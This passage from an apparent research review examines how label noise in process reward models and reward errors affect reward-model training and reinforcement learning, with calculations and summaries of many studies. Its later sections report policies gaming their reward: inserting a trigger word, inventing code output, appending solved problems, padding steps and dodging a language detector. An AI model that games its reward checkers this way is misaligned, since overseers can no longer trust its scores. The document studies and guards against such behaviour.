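### Gains on comparable data

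Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the training solutions differ, so the next table compares each method with a baseline from the same paper.

| Change | F1 before | F1 after | Outside model behind the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge labels instead of rollout labels (Zhang and colleagues) | 40.1 | 46.5 | Yes, 72B judge |
| SCAN's denoising (Ding and colleagues) | 52.5 | 60.8 | No, though a 32B model filtered both sets |
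| Discounting repaired continuations (Xie and colleagues) | 30.4 | 44.3 | Yes, but only a 7B judge |
| Relabelling after that (Xie and colleagues) | 44.3 | 57.4 | No |
| Random buffer and last-step weight (Sun and colleagues) | 28.5 | 49.1 | No |
| Choosing uncertain solutions (Han and colleagues) | 36.7 | 40.3 | No |
| Confident self-labelling (Gan, Zhou and colleagues) | 56.6 | 2.1 | No |
| Outcome labels with break and repair (Gan, Zhou and colleagues) | 56.6 | 65.8 | Yes, 72B reward model for selecting data |

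The largest gains were over the weakest baselines, where there was more to correct. Corrections made without a stronger model have brought rollout-trained PRMs roughly level with the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. None of these corrections has brought a PRM near the 73.5 scored by the one whose data was filtered by a 72-billion-parameter judge.

### Standard methods that nobody seems to have tried

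Some of these corrections resemble standard methods. Consensus filtering selects data much as co-teaching does, but it uses a separate judge instead of training a second network. SCAN divides by self-confidence, which roughly corrects for a false rejection rate that varies by problem.

But nobody appears to have tested the standard methods themselves on step labels. These include the unbiased loss, forward correction, peer loss, generalised and symmetric cross-entropy, co-teaching and confident learning. A Dawid–Skene model of rollout and judge votes is also untried, but it would be a natural alternative to consensus filtering. A developer could use it to keep the solutions that the filter discards and give each doubtful step a probability, given a third rater or a checked sample to estimate the error rates.

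## How does remaining label error affect a trained reward model?

Corrected labels still contain mistakes, and how much these harm a PRM depends largely on whether they follow a pattern that the PRM can learn. More data can make up for random mistakes, which make each label less informative, but it reinforces systematic ones, because the PRM learns mistakes that recur on the same kinds of step.

### Random mistakes average out

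A PRM can be much more accurate than the labels it is trained on, because it treats similar steps alike and so in effect pools their labels. Suppose a rater flips each label with the same probability η, so that J = 1 − 2η. If η is 20%, any single label is right 80% of the time. But if the training data contains nine similar steps that are all correct, most of their labels will be wrong only 2% of the time.

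Pooling takes more data when J is small. Suppose one kind of step is correct 60% of the time and another 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points. If 20% of labels are flipped, the rater accepts 56% of the first kind and 44% of the second, so the gap shrinks to 12 points, which is J (here 0.6) times its original size. For a given number of labels, the sampling error in each average hardly changes, and it falls with the square root of that number. Telling the two kinds apart as reliably as before therefore takes about 1/J² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many here.

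| Labels flipped | J | Labels needed, relative to accurate labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |

The rule is only approximate when the two error rates differ. For completers with J between 0.22 and 0.33, like those Xie and colleagues tested, it implies that training would need 9 to 21 times as many labels, even if all the completers' mistakes were random.

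It also understates how many labels are needed to score clear steps accurately. If 95% of a certain kind of step are correct, accurate labels for those steps hardly vary, but flipping some of the labels adds variation. At a 20% flip rate, estimating the 95% figure takes about ten times as many labels as it would with accurate labels, for the same precision. Learning that such steps are usually correct still takes only a few labels.

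### What flipped labels do to the gradient

Li and colleagues, who studied PRMs for problems with images, derived the effect of flipped labels on training. They treat the PRM as a logistic regression on φ, a list of numbers that represents the step. Let q be the probability that the step is correct, and let Y be its label, 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". Once the PRM has the best possible parameters, its score is q, and the gradient from one label is

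(q − Y) φ

If the labels are accurate, this averages zero, and its mean squared size is q(1 − q)‖φ‖². If the rater flips labels with probability η, the chance of a "correct" label becomes p₁ = q + η(1 − 2q). The squared gradient is (1 − q)²‖φ‖² for a "correct" label and q²‖φ‖² for a "wrong" one. Leaving out the common factor ‖φ‖², the mean is

p₁(1 − q)² + (1 − p₁)q² = q(1 − q) + η(1 − 2q)²

The paper writes the right-hand side in the equivalent form (1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η. Flipping adds nothing at q = 0.5, and its effect grows as the step becomes clearer and q approaches 0 or 1. At q = 0.95, a flip rate of 20% raises the mean square from 0.05 to 0.21. Flipping also changes the average gradient from zero to −η(1 − 2q)φ, which pushes scores towards 0.5.

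Li and colleagues interpret the first term of their version as the learning signal, which is multiplied by 1 − 4η. This is too pessimistic, because it implies that the signal vanishes at a flip rate of 25%, where J is still 0.5 and the PRM can still learn from the labels. Fisher information is a better measure because it describes how precisely a label determines the model's parameters. For a step with q = 0.5, flipping multiplies the Fisher information by exactly J², which agrees with the data requirement above.

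### Labels that rest on one lucky continuation

Rollout labels based on very few successes are noisier than others. The dataset in this study has hard labels based on 16 continuations per step. Li and colleagues call a step unreliable if the completer's chance of success from it is below a chosen threshold, and they calculate the probability of this from the number of successes. With a threshold of 0.2 and a uniform prior over the chance of success, a step with one success out of 16 has an 88% probability of being unreliable. The probability falls to 24% with four successes and 0.3% with eight.

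To see how such labels affect training, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different quarters of the 565,000-solution dataset. It tested the resulting PRMs on 2,866 solutions with human step labels. The F1 here measures how well a PRM classifies single steps, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench scores.

| Training solutions | F1 |
|---|---|
| All | 65.1 |
| Random quarter | 63.4 |
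| Quarter with the lowest success rates | 64.2 |
| Quarter favouring solutions with both labels | 64.7 |
| Quarter whose "correct" labels had the most successes | 62.8 |
| Quarter chosen for both mixed labels and success rates | 65.5 |

The mixed-label and low-success quarters compared earlier differ by only half a point. That gap could be chance, because random subsets containing 5% to 25% of the data scored between 62.9 and 63.4, with no consistent trend by size. The low-success quarter scored 1.3 points below the best quarter. It beat the random quarter, probably because it had more steps labelled "wrong".

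The best quarter came from a score that multiplies the two properties:

(p(1 − p) + 0.05) × R

Here p is the share of a solution's steps labelled "correct", and R is the average success rate of those steps. A solution with two-thirds of its steps labelled "correct" and an R of 0.7 scores 0.19, while one with every step labelled "correct" and an R of 0.9 scores 0.045. For one model, training on 10% of the data, chosen by this score, matched training on the full dataset. A second model needed 25%.

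Reversing the doubtful labels made the PRM worse. Counting steps with one success as wrong lowered the full dataset's F1 from 65.1 to 64.3, and also counting those with two as wrong lowered it to 63.0. Many of these steps must have been correct steps in hard problems. It is therefore better to give a label with a low success count less weight than to reverse it.

Using all the data instead of a random quarter raised F1 by less than two points. Li and colleagues attribute this small gain to noisy gradients and redundant data. Systematic error could also contribute, because extra labels from the same completer would contain the same kinds of mistakes.

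### More data can make a mistake firmer

The next table shows why adding data has opposite effects on the two kinds of error. It assumes the PRM learns the majority label for each kind of step. In the last column, the rater accepts 58% of one kind of wrong step, which is the false acceptance rate estimated earlier for one of the completers.

| Similar steps in the data | Chance of learning the wrong verdict, 20% of labels wrong | Chance of learning the wrong verdict, 58% of labels wrong |
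|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 65% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 79% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 95% |

With little data, the PRM sometimes rejects the wrong steps by luck. With plenty, it reliably accepts them.

Xie and colleagues give examples of learned mistakes. Their PRM trained on uncorrected rollout labels gave a score of 0.89 to the false conclusion that 481 is prime and 0.87 to the next step, which relied on it. After label correction and relabelling, the scores fell to 0.36 and 0.41. The uncorrected PRM also made the opposite mistake, giving only 0.40 to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10, which the final PRM scored at 0.89. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur.

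Ding and colleagues found that a PRM trained on uncorrected rollout labels soon began to overfit. Training for several passes over the same data also led to rapid overfitting, though it was slower with human labels. These results don't separate the two kinds of error, because a network that sees the same labels repeatedly can memorise random mistakes too. With corrected labels, Xie's PRM kept improving as the number of solutions grew from 16,000 to 128,000, with its F1 on the MATH portion of ProcessBench rising from 44.6 to 64.6.

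A PRM's remaining mistakes may also be concentrated in certain kinds of step. In a small check by Ding and colleagues, their PRM was right on 15 of 20 calculation errors, 10 of 20 conceptual errors and 9 of 20 logical errors. Less reliable labels for logic could explain the difference, but so could logic being harder to judge.

### Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

The most direct test would be to flip step labels at known rates, retrain the PRM each time and measure the damage, but no published study appears to have done this. Jia and colleagues corrupted labels on whole solutions. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) corrupted labels on whole runs of simple navigation games and a moon-landing simulation. They trained models to learn a reward for every step from the total for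 a run, and tracked how those step rewards deteriorated as label noise rose from 0 to 50%.

The closest evidence from language models concerns preference labels, which record which of two responses a person preferred. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to half of the training pairs. Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion), several times at each swap rate.

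Corrupting 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The reward margin, the average score difference between the preferred and the rejected response, was more sensitive and halved at 16% corruption for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

Label error can shrink the margin between two responses without changing which one ranks higher. If an ideal model gives one response a 95% chance of being preferred, flipping 16% of the labels lowers that to about 80%. The score difference falls from 2.9 to 1.4, but the same response still scores higher. This arithmetic fits the DeBERTa results well, but it predicts a larger loss for Gemma than Wu observed.

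Which pairs were corrupted mattered more. Wu corrupted 30% of the pairs, choosing either those with the largest margins or those with the smallest. DeBERTa reversed its original preference on 23% of pairs when the largest-margin pairs were corrupted and on 40% when the smallest-margin pairs were. Randomly corrupting half the labels, which leaves no information in them, gave 44%. Rollout and judge labels also tend to be wrong on hard steps, so an experiment that flipped step labels uniformly would probably understate the harm from real errors.

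Wu then used the corrupted models to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the uncorrupted model. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%. Yet every corrupted model scored its own choices higher as the number of candidates grew, so a user could not detect the shrinking benefit from those scores. The model trained on 50% corruption also came to favour longer responses.

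These figures don't transfer directly to step labels. Swapping preferences adds symmetric noise by design, whereas step labels have two different error rates, an uneven base rate and mistakes that cluster within solutions. The uncorrupted model is also an imperfect standard, because it was trained on preference labels that people often dispute. Test-set accuracy can barely change while the scores deteriorate, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to step labels, since best-of-8 accuracy similarly hides differences between them.

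### From step scores to a solution score

Small per-step error rates add up over a solution, as in the ProcessBench task. If a PRM wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it flags 40% of flawless ten-step solutions. To flag only 5% of them, it could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of correct steps.

This effect is smaller when the false rejections are clustered in a few solutions. If the PRM wrongly rejects half the steps in a tenth of the solutions and none in the rest, its false rejection rate per step is still 5%, but it flags only about 10% of solutions.

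Xie's first PRM passed 92.7% of flawless GSM8K solutions but only 54.6% of flawless Omni-MATH ones. The PRM must reject correct steps much more often on hard problems, because length can't explain most of the drop. If the error rate per step were the same and mistakes were independent, Omni-MATH solutions would need to be eight times as long as GSM8K ones to explain it. The final PRM had the same weakness, passing 95.1% of flawless solutions on GSM8K and 61.9% on Omni-MATH.

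To choose among solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, Ding and colleagues took the lowest, and Li and colleagues averaged them. The table compares the three methods on invented examples in which every step not mentioned scores 0.95.

| Solution | Lowest score | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, ten steps | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
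| Sound, ten steps, one wrongly scored 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Flawed, ten steps, error scored 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Flawed, three steps, error scored 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

If a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, a single real error lowers it sharply, but so does a single false rejection of a correct step. The mean is less sensitive to both. In a thirty-step solution, an error scored 0.10 would lower the mean by only 0.03.

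The product ranks the short flawed solution above the long sound one, as it did in the earlier example with raw scores. Random label noise makes this worse by pulling scores towards 0.5. If it lowers the score of a sound step from 0.95 to 0.80, the product for ten sound steps falls from 0.60 to 0.11, while the minimum and the mean fall only to 0.80. This matters less when the candidates have similar lengths, because the product falls by a similar amount for all of them.

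Ding and colleagues compared the minimum step score with the last step's score for best-of-8 selection. The last step's score did slightly better for one of their PRMs (69.3% against 69.1%) and worse for the other (68.9% against 70.1%). They also added up the scores of all solutions that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. With the minimum as the solution score, this gave 69.3% for the first PRM and 70.2% for the second. A single false rejection does less harm with this method, because other solutions can still add to the right answer's total.

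### Why small errors grow during guided sampling

A PRM can also guide a model as it writes. At each step the model proposes continuations, and the sampler is more likely to choose those with high scores. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors too small to matter at any single step can accumulate until this guidance fails.

Their theory covers PRMs that act as value models, estimating the expected final reward from the current point. The sampler picks each next step with probability proportional to

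(model's probability of the step) × (estimated value after the step)

If the estimates are exact, the finished texts exactly follow the intended distribution, which weights the model's probability for each text by that text's final reward.

In the paper's three-letter example, a model writes strings of length H by choosing a, b or c at random. A string earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c, and 0 otherwise. The true value of a partial string is 0 if it contains a c and (2/3)ᵐ otherwise, where m is the number of letters still to come. The intended distribution therefore gives every string of a's and b's the same probability.

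Now suppose the estimate is too high by a fraction ε whenever the latest letter is a, and exact otherwise. The sampler then chooses a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2, which is 52.4% for ε = 0.1. Over H letters, the expected number of extra a's grows in proportion to H, but the random variation in the number of a's grows only with √H, so the bias eventually exceeds that variation.

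Total variation distance measures how far the sampler's distribution is from the correct one. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and it is 1 when they don't overlap. With ε = 0.1, it is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. Every string still avoids c, so the sampler never produces a wrong answer here, but it produces the right answers in the wrong proportions.

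A second example is closer to the late error detection common in rollout labels. A model writes 0s and 1s, and 1s should make up 73% of the digits. The PRM's value estimates are correct but one step late, so all the candidates for the next digit get the same score. The sampler then chooses at random, and only half the digits are 1s. The PRM has no effect, even though no estimate is wrong by more than a factor of two.

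Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that errors don't build up if the estimates are consistent, meaning they are the exact values for some other final reward. Training a PRM to predict each step's value separately doesn't ensure that its estimates meet this condition.

### How backtracking limits the damage

The paper's remedy, called VGB, lets the sampler delete steps as well as add them. It works as a random walk over partial texts:

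1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current text.
2. Otherwise, move to a neighbouring text. Deleting the latest step has a weight equal to the current text's estimated value. Adding a step has the same weight as in ordinary guided sampling.
3. Repeat for a set number of moves. If the final text is incomplete, start again.

An inflated estimate makes the walk more likely to enter a partial text, but also more likely to leave it by backtracking. In the middle of a three-letter string with ε = 0.1, a walk that moves will backtrack 51.2% of the time after an a and 48.8% of the time after a b. In the long run the two effects cancel, so if the final reward is known exactly, the complete texts have the intended distribution even though the estimates along the way are wrong. Backtracking also helps when a low score arrives late, because the walk can still undo the bad step.

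The guarantee requires every estimate to be within a factor F of the true value. The number of moves then grows roughly as H²F⁴, and restarting adds another factor of H. This takes far less computation than writing whole texts and discarding the bad ones, where the number of attempts can grow exponentially with length.

Some PRM errors are too large for this guarantee to be useful. If a PRM gives 0.01 to a sound partial solution whose true chance of success is 0.5, F is at least 50 and F⁴ is over six million. If it gives a positive score to a partial solution that can never succeed, no finite F is large enough. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for errors that are small on average. It ensures that the sampler doesn't produce most of the intended texts far less often than it should. The number of moves for this result grows as H⁵.

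In experiments with trained value estimates, backtracking matched the intended distribution better than ordinary guided sampling on the three-letter task, and its advantage grew with length. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92 to 70 but made no clear difference to the types of object in the tests. Most of the gains required extra computation. To save time, the team stopped each walk at the first complete text, which the theory doesn't cover. None of the tasks involved step-by-step mathematics, so they don't show how much backtracking would help with a PRM trained on noisy step labels.

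## How much reward error can reinforcement learning absorb?

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes solutions, gets a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kinds that got the highest rewards. Random reward errors mostly slow learning. But if training reliably rewards some kind of wrong solution, the policy can learn to produce it, even if it rarely did at the start.

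Most of the evidence concerns rewards for final answers, where a program, a set of tests or a model judge checks whether the answer is right. Only some of this evidence applies to step rewards.

### Why J = 0 is the turning point

In group-normalised training, the policy writes several solutions to the same problem, and each gets a reward of 1 or 0. The best-known version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It turns each reward into an advantage:

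advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every solution in a group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive how reward errors affect this process. Suppose the policy gives a wrong solution to some problem with probability w = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a single adjustable number. The rater has a false acceptance rate a, a false rejection rate r and an acceptance gap J.

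1. A correct solution earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a, so correct solutions earn J more.
2. Normalising subtracts the same mean from both and divides by the standard deviation s, so the gap between their advantages is J/s. Here s = √(A(1 − A)), where A = a + J(1 − w) is the share of solutions that the rater accepts.
3. The update moves z by the average of each solution's advantage times the slope of its log-probability, which is 1 − w for a wrong solution and −w for a correct one. This average is −w(1 − w)J/s.
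4. A small change in z changes w by w(1 − w) times as much.

With learning rate η, the share of wrong solutions therefore changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J / s) w² (1 − w)²

Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J alone sets the direction. Wrong solutions die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, their share only drifts at random. As long as J is positive, noise changes only how fast wrong solutions die out.

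The slowdown depends on how many solutions are wrong. For the rater with a = 0.4 and r = 0.05 from earlier examples, training runs at 59% of its clean speed when half the solutions are wrong, but at 24% when 1% are wrong. With no false rejections, w eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With any false rejections, it eventually falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/t.

### The code-generation experiment

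Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then randomly flipped the results at chosen rates. The table gives accuracy on 594 held-out problems, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model scored about 12.8%.

| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
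| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. Training stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment didn't show whether they would eventually reach the same final performance.

False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J. The paper links this to the late-stage rates, but by those rates the run with no false rejections should have done better, and it did worse. The early stage explains the difference better. For a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, the equation gives 52% of the clean speed with only false rejections and 23% with only false acceptances. Learning is faster with only false rejections because the rater then accepts almost nothing, which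 makes s much smaller.

The theory assumes that the error rates depend only on whether a solution is correct. It treats each problem separately and describes average movement when groups are large and updates are small. The policy must also solve the problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there are no correct solutions to reinforce. The main result leaves out the penalty that many training runs impose for drifting from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, w settles at a level that depends on J, so noise then affects the final value of w too.

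### A mistake that always passes

The first of these assumptions is the most important. Suppose a rater accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, except for one kind of wrong solution that it always accepts. If that kind makes up 5% of wrong solutions at the start, the false acceptance rate is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145, so J is 0.755. The policy gains by switching to the always-accepted kind, which earns an average reward of 1.0 while correct solutions earn 0.9, even though a developer who looked only at J would expect training to go well.

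The next table is a new calculation for this case, which Rad and colleagues don't work through. It assumes that half the solutions are correct at the start, and that each kind's share grows at a rate equal to its average reward minus the average over all solutions. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Time | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Always-accepted mistake | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
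| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 0.52 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 91% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 88% | under 0.1% | 12% | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 73% | under 0.1% | 27% | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 50% | under 0.1% | 50% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 50 | 12% | under 0.1% | 88% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

Accuracy climbs to 91% and then collapses, while the average reward rises throughout. The J = 0 rule still holds at each moment, but J changes during training because the ordinary mistakes disappear first, leaving only wrong solutions that the rater accepts.

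The calculation simplifies how GRPO works. In the full equations of Rad and colleagues, rare kinds of solution change more slowly, so the takeover would take longer. A real policy might also stop producing the bad kind before it could spread. Still, a high average J isn't enough. To be safe, the rater must accept correct work more often than it accepts any kind of mistake the policy can learn to repeat. The dangerous kind is easy to miss, because a random check of 200 starting solutions would include only about five examples of it.

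False rejections make the problem worse by lowering the average reward for correct solutions. If this rater accepted every correct solution, the mistake it always accepts would get the same reward rather than a higher one, and accuracy would level off at about 95%.

To spread, a mistake must also be rewarded on many problems. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains that rewarding a response on one problem makes it more likely, but every problem where the rater rejects that response makes it less likely again. Training therefore amplifies wrong answers that the rater accepts on many problems and suppresses those it accepts on only a few.

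### Planted loopholes

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding loopholes to a perfect checker for decimal sums. Training with the perfect checker raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B from about 20% to about 90%.

One loophole made the reward accept any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the code's output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training. The outcome depended mainly on how often the policy already used the word and whether responses containing it tended to be right.

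The starting error rate was a poor predictor of training results. When the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the true value, accuracy leveled off. When it accepted errors on only one side, results were worse, even though halving the range of accepted answers lowered the starting false acceptance rate. This was probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

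Systematic false rejections did less damage. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, nearly all correct answers failed at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repeated words.

Using the perfect checker on one update in ten was enough to prevent a plateau in accuracy, but preventing a collapse required using it on one update in two. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger while also solving the problem.

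Some false acceptances can't be exploited. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies leaky unit tests, which pass wrong programs. The wrong programs in this study look like honest attempts rather than tricks. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a set of basic Python problems, leaky tests raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed held-out accuracy, and that false acceptances didn't increase over 800 updates.

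### Two studies that seem to disagree

Studies that train on wrong reference answers have reached opposite conclusions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found results close to those from clean data with up to 30% wrong answers, and up to 70% for some models. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found no safe level of wrong answers.

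| | Rahman, Shen and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Source of wrong answers | The policy's most frequent wrong answer in 96 attempts | Wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Check that they were wrong | Only the answer-matching program | GPT-5 Pro, answer matching, a GPT-5 judge and human checks |
| Models | Qwen2.5 and Llama, 1.5B to 8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematics |
| Problems | 2,048, of medium difficulty for the policy | 12,769 |
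| Main result | Near clean at 30%; Qwen near clean up to 70% on mathematics and science; Llama worse from 50% | Loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise, rising to 9.8 at 100% |

Both teams used a model's own wrong answers as the noise, so the type of noise can't explain this conflict. It does help explain why some other studies found high tolerance. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with flipped rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training without noise. On those questions, any wrong answer earned the reward, so training didn't push the model towards a particular one.

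Contaminated labels explain part of the difference. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers in another team's dataset were right, because a problem had several valid answers or the matching program missed an equivalent form. If the same share applied to the Rahman and Shen data, their 30% would really be 25% and their 70% would be 59%. Their models would then look more tolerant than they are, but not by enough to account for the whole gap.

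The amount of clean data probably matters more. At 70% noise, 614 of the 2,048 problems still had right answers. The same paper found that Qwen models improved nearly as much on mathematics from eight clean problems as from 2,048, so these models had far more clean data than they needed. Llama models needed more clean data and fitted wrong answers almost as easily as right ones. Further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning allowed a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to improve even at 70% noise.

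The two teams also set different standards. A loss of two or three points can look small on a training curve and still matter. Their results are therefore mostly compatible. Strong mathematics models can keep improving when trained with many wrong answers, but they usually end up somewhat worse than with clean ones.

Test data can also be contaminated. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Training may then raise scores by drawing out memorized material, regardless of the reward. Both teams also tested on problems from the 2025 AIME, which are a better guide because they are newer.

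Zhu and Kang tried five improved algorithms at 50% noise. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training without noise. One of them corrects for noise and received the true noise rate, but it still failed, probably because it assumes the same error rates for every problem. When a reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct solution and accepts one particular wrong answer, so J is below zero for that problem.

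Naturally occurring errors also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples for writing database queries. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original set than on the corrected set.

### What happens when the reward scores steps

A trained PRM always gives the same score to the same step in the same context, so its mistakes are repeatable and a policy can learn to produce the steps that the PRM overrates. In one study surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a PRM as the reward reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 71.1% to 31.2%. In another, 43% of the gain in PRM reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the policy's solutions. Much of what the policy had learned was therefore to use wording that the PRM scored highly.

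Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, who built ScalePRM, saw a cruder exploit in which their policy attempted the given problem and then appended a different, already solved problem. Without rules on answer format, the step-judging reward models gave these responses full marks within 50 to 100 updates. When step scores counted for 40% of the reward, the policy also wrote more and more steps.

Step rewards can also distract an agent from finishing the task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained on both step and outcome rewards. With a fixed weight on the step reward, the agent did worse than with outcome rewards alone on all but one type of task. After update 30, its step reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell, and it often gathered evidence without committing to a result. Reducing the step weight to zero between updates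 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

### Summed and minimum credit

Some of these exploits come from how training combines the scores. Summed credit gives a step the total of all step rewards from that point on, while minimum credit gives it the lowest of those rewards. Suppose a sound five-step solution scores 0.9 on every step, and a twelve-step solution scores 0.1 on one error and 0.9 on eleven easy steps. The flawed solution has the higher sum, 10.0 against 4.5, because of its extra easy steps, but the lower minimum, 0.1 against 0.9.

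*Stop Summation* (2025), which introduces a minimum-credit method called PURE, reports that a policy trained with summed credit learned to write "thinking" steps without solving the problem. But minimum credit can't fix a PRM that overrates a whole response. The paper also describes policies that put everything into one very long step, or replied only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". In one run that combined PURE with final-answer rewards and doubled the step rewards, accuracy collapsed at update 365.

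### Rewarding only the steps before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRM only to find the first error in solutions with a wrong final answer. The PRM is the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues released, and the first step it scores below 0.8 counts as the error. The steps before the error get a reward of 0.5, and the error and all later steps get 0. A solution with a right final answer gets a reward of 1.

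The table gives average accuracy over eight sets of competition and other mathematics problems.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Final answer mixed with average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Wrong solutions scored by share of steps before the error | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| Steps before the error rewarded separately | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

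Mixing the average step score into the reward did worse than ignoring the process reward model (PRM), while the new method gained 1.4 to 1.9 points using the same PRM. The new method limits the damage from false acceptances because even if the PRM misses every error in a solution with a wrong answer, the steps receive only half as much reward as those in a solution with a right answer. Wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer still receive full reward.

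The policy still exploited this design when the team rewarded every step before the error. It split its work into many tiny steps to collect more reward before the PRM flagged a mistake. The team greatly reduced the splitting by not rewarding the last part before the error, equal in length to the problem statement.

### Correcting the reward or retraining the PRM

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of the unbiased PRM training loss is to replace each reward R with (R − a)/J. This correction has no effect before group normalisation, because subtracting the mean removes a and dividing by the standard deviation removes J. It has to come after normalisation, where it can change the size of the update.

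A forward correction needs only the false rejection rate. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when a checker rejected certain answer formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. Another correction, which used error rates estimated from a labelled sample, gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with reward models. None of these tests involved step rewards or exploitable mistakes. Correcting an average rate wouldn't solve the earlier example, in which one mistake is always accepted, because that mistake would still receive more reward than correct work.

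Retraining the PRM directly addresses the errors that the policy exploits. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a fixed PRM loses accuracy as the policy changes. The PRIME method, which Bista (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, derives step rewards from outcome labels and the policy's own solutions, so it can update the PRM without new step labels. But a wrong step can't be detected from outcome labels if the solution still reaches the right answer.

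The clearest figures on retraining come from a judge that grades whole answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained the judge on short strings known to fool it. Across ten runs, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search still found strings that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so one round of retraining may not be enough.

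### Which thresholds apply to step rewards

The J = 0 threshold still applies as a minimum requirement, because a PRM that accepts wrong steps at least as often as correct ones can't push the policy towards correct steps. J must be measured on the current policy's own steps, since error rates shift as solutions change. Most raters easily exceed the threshold, as did even the weak rollout labels that Xie and colleagues checked, so exploitable mistakes are usually the greater danger.

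A positive J for steps doesn't guarantee a positive J for whole solutions when their lengths differ. If a solution passes only when the PRM accepts every step, a short flawed solution can pass more often than a long sound one, as in the earlier comparison of multiplied step scores. A policy could then get more reward by writing short, flawed solutions, even though the PRM's mistakes are random.

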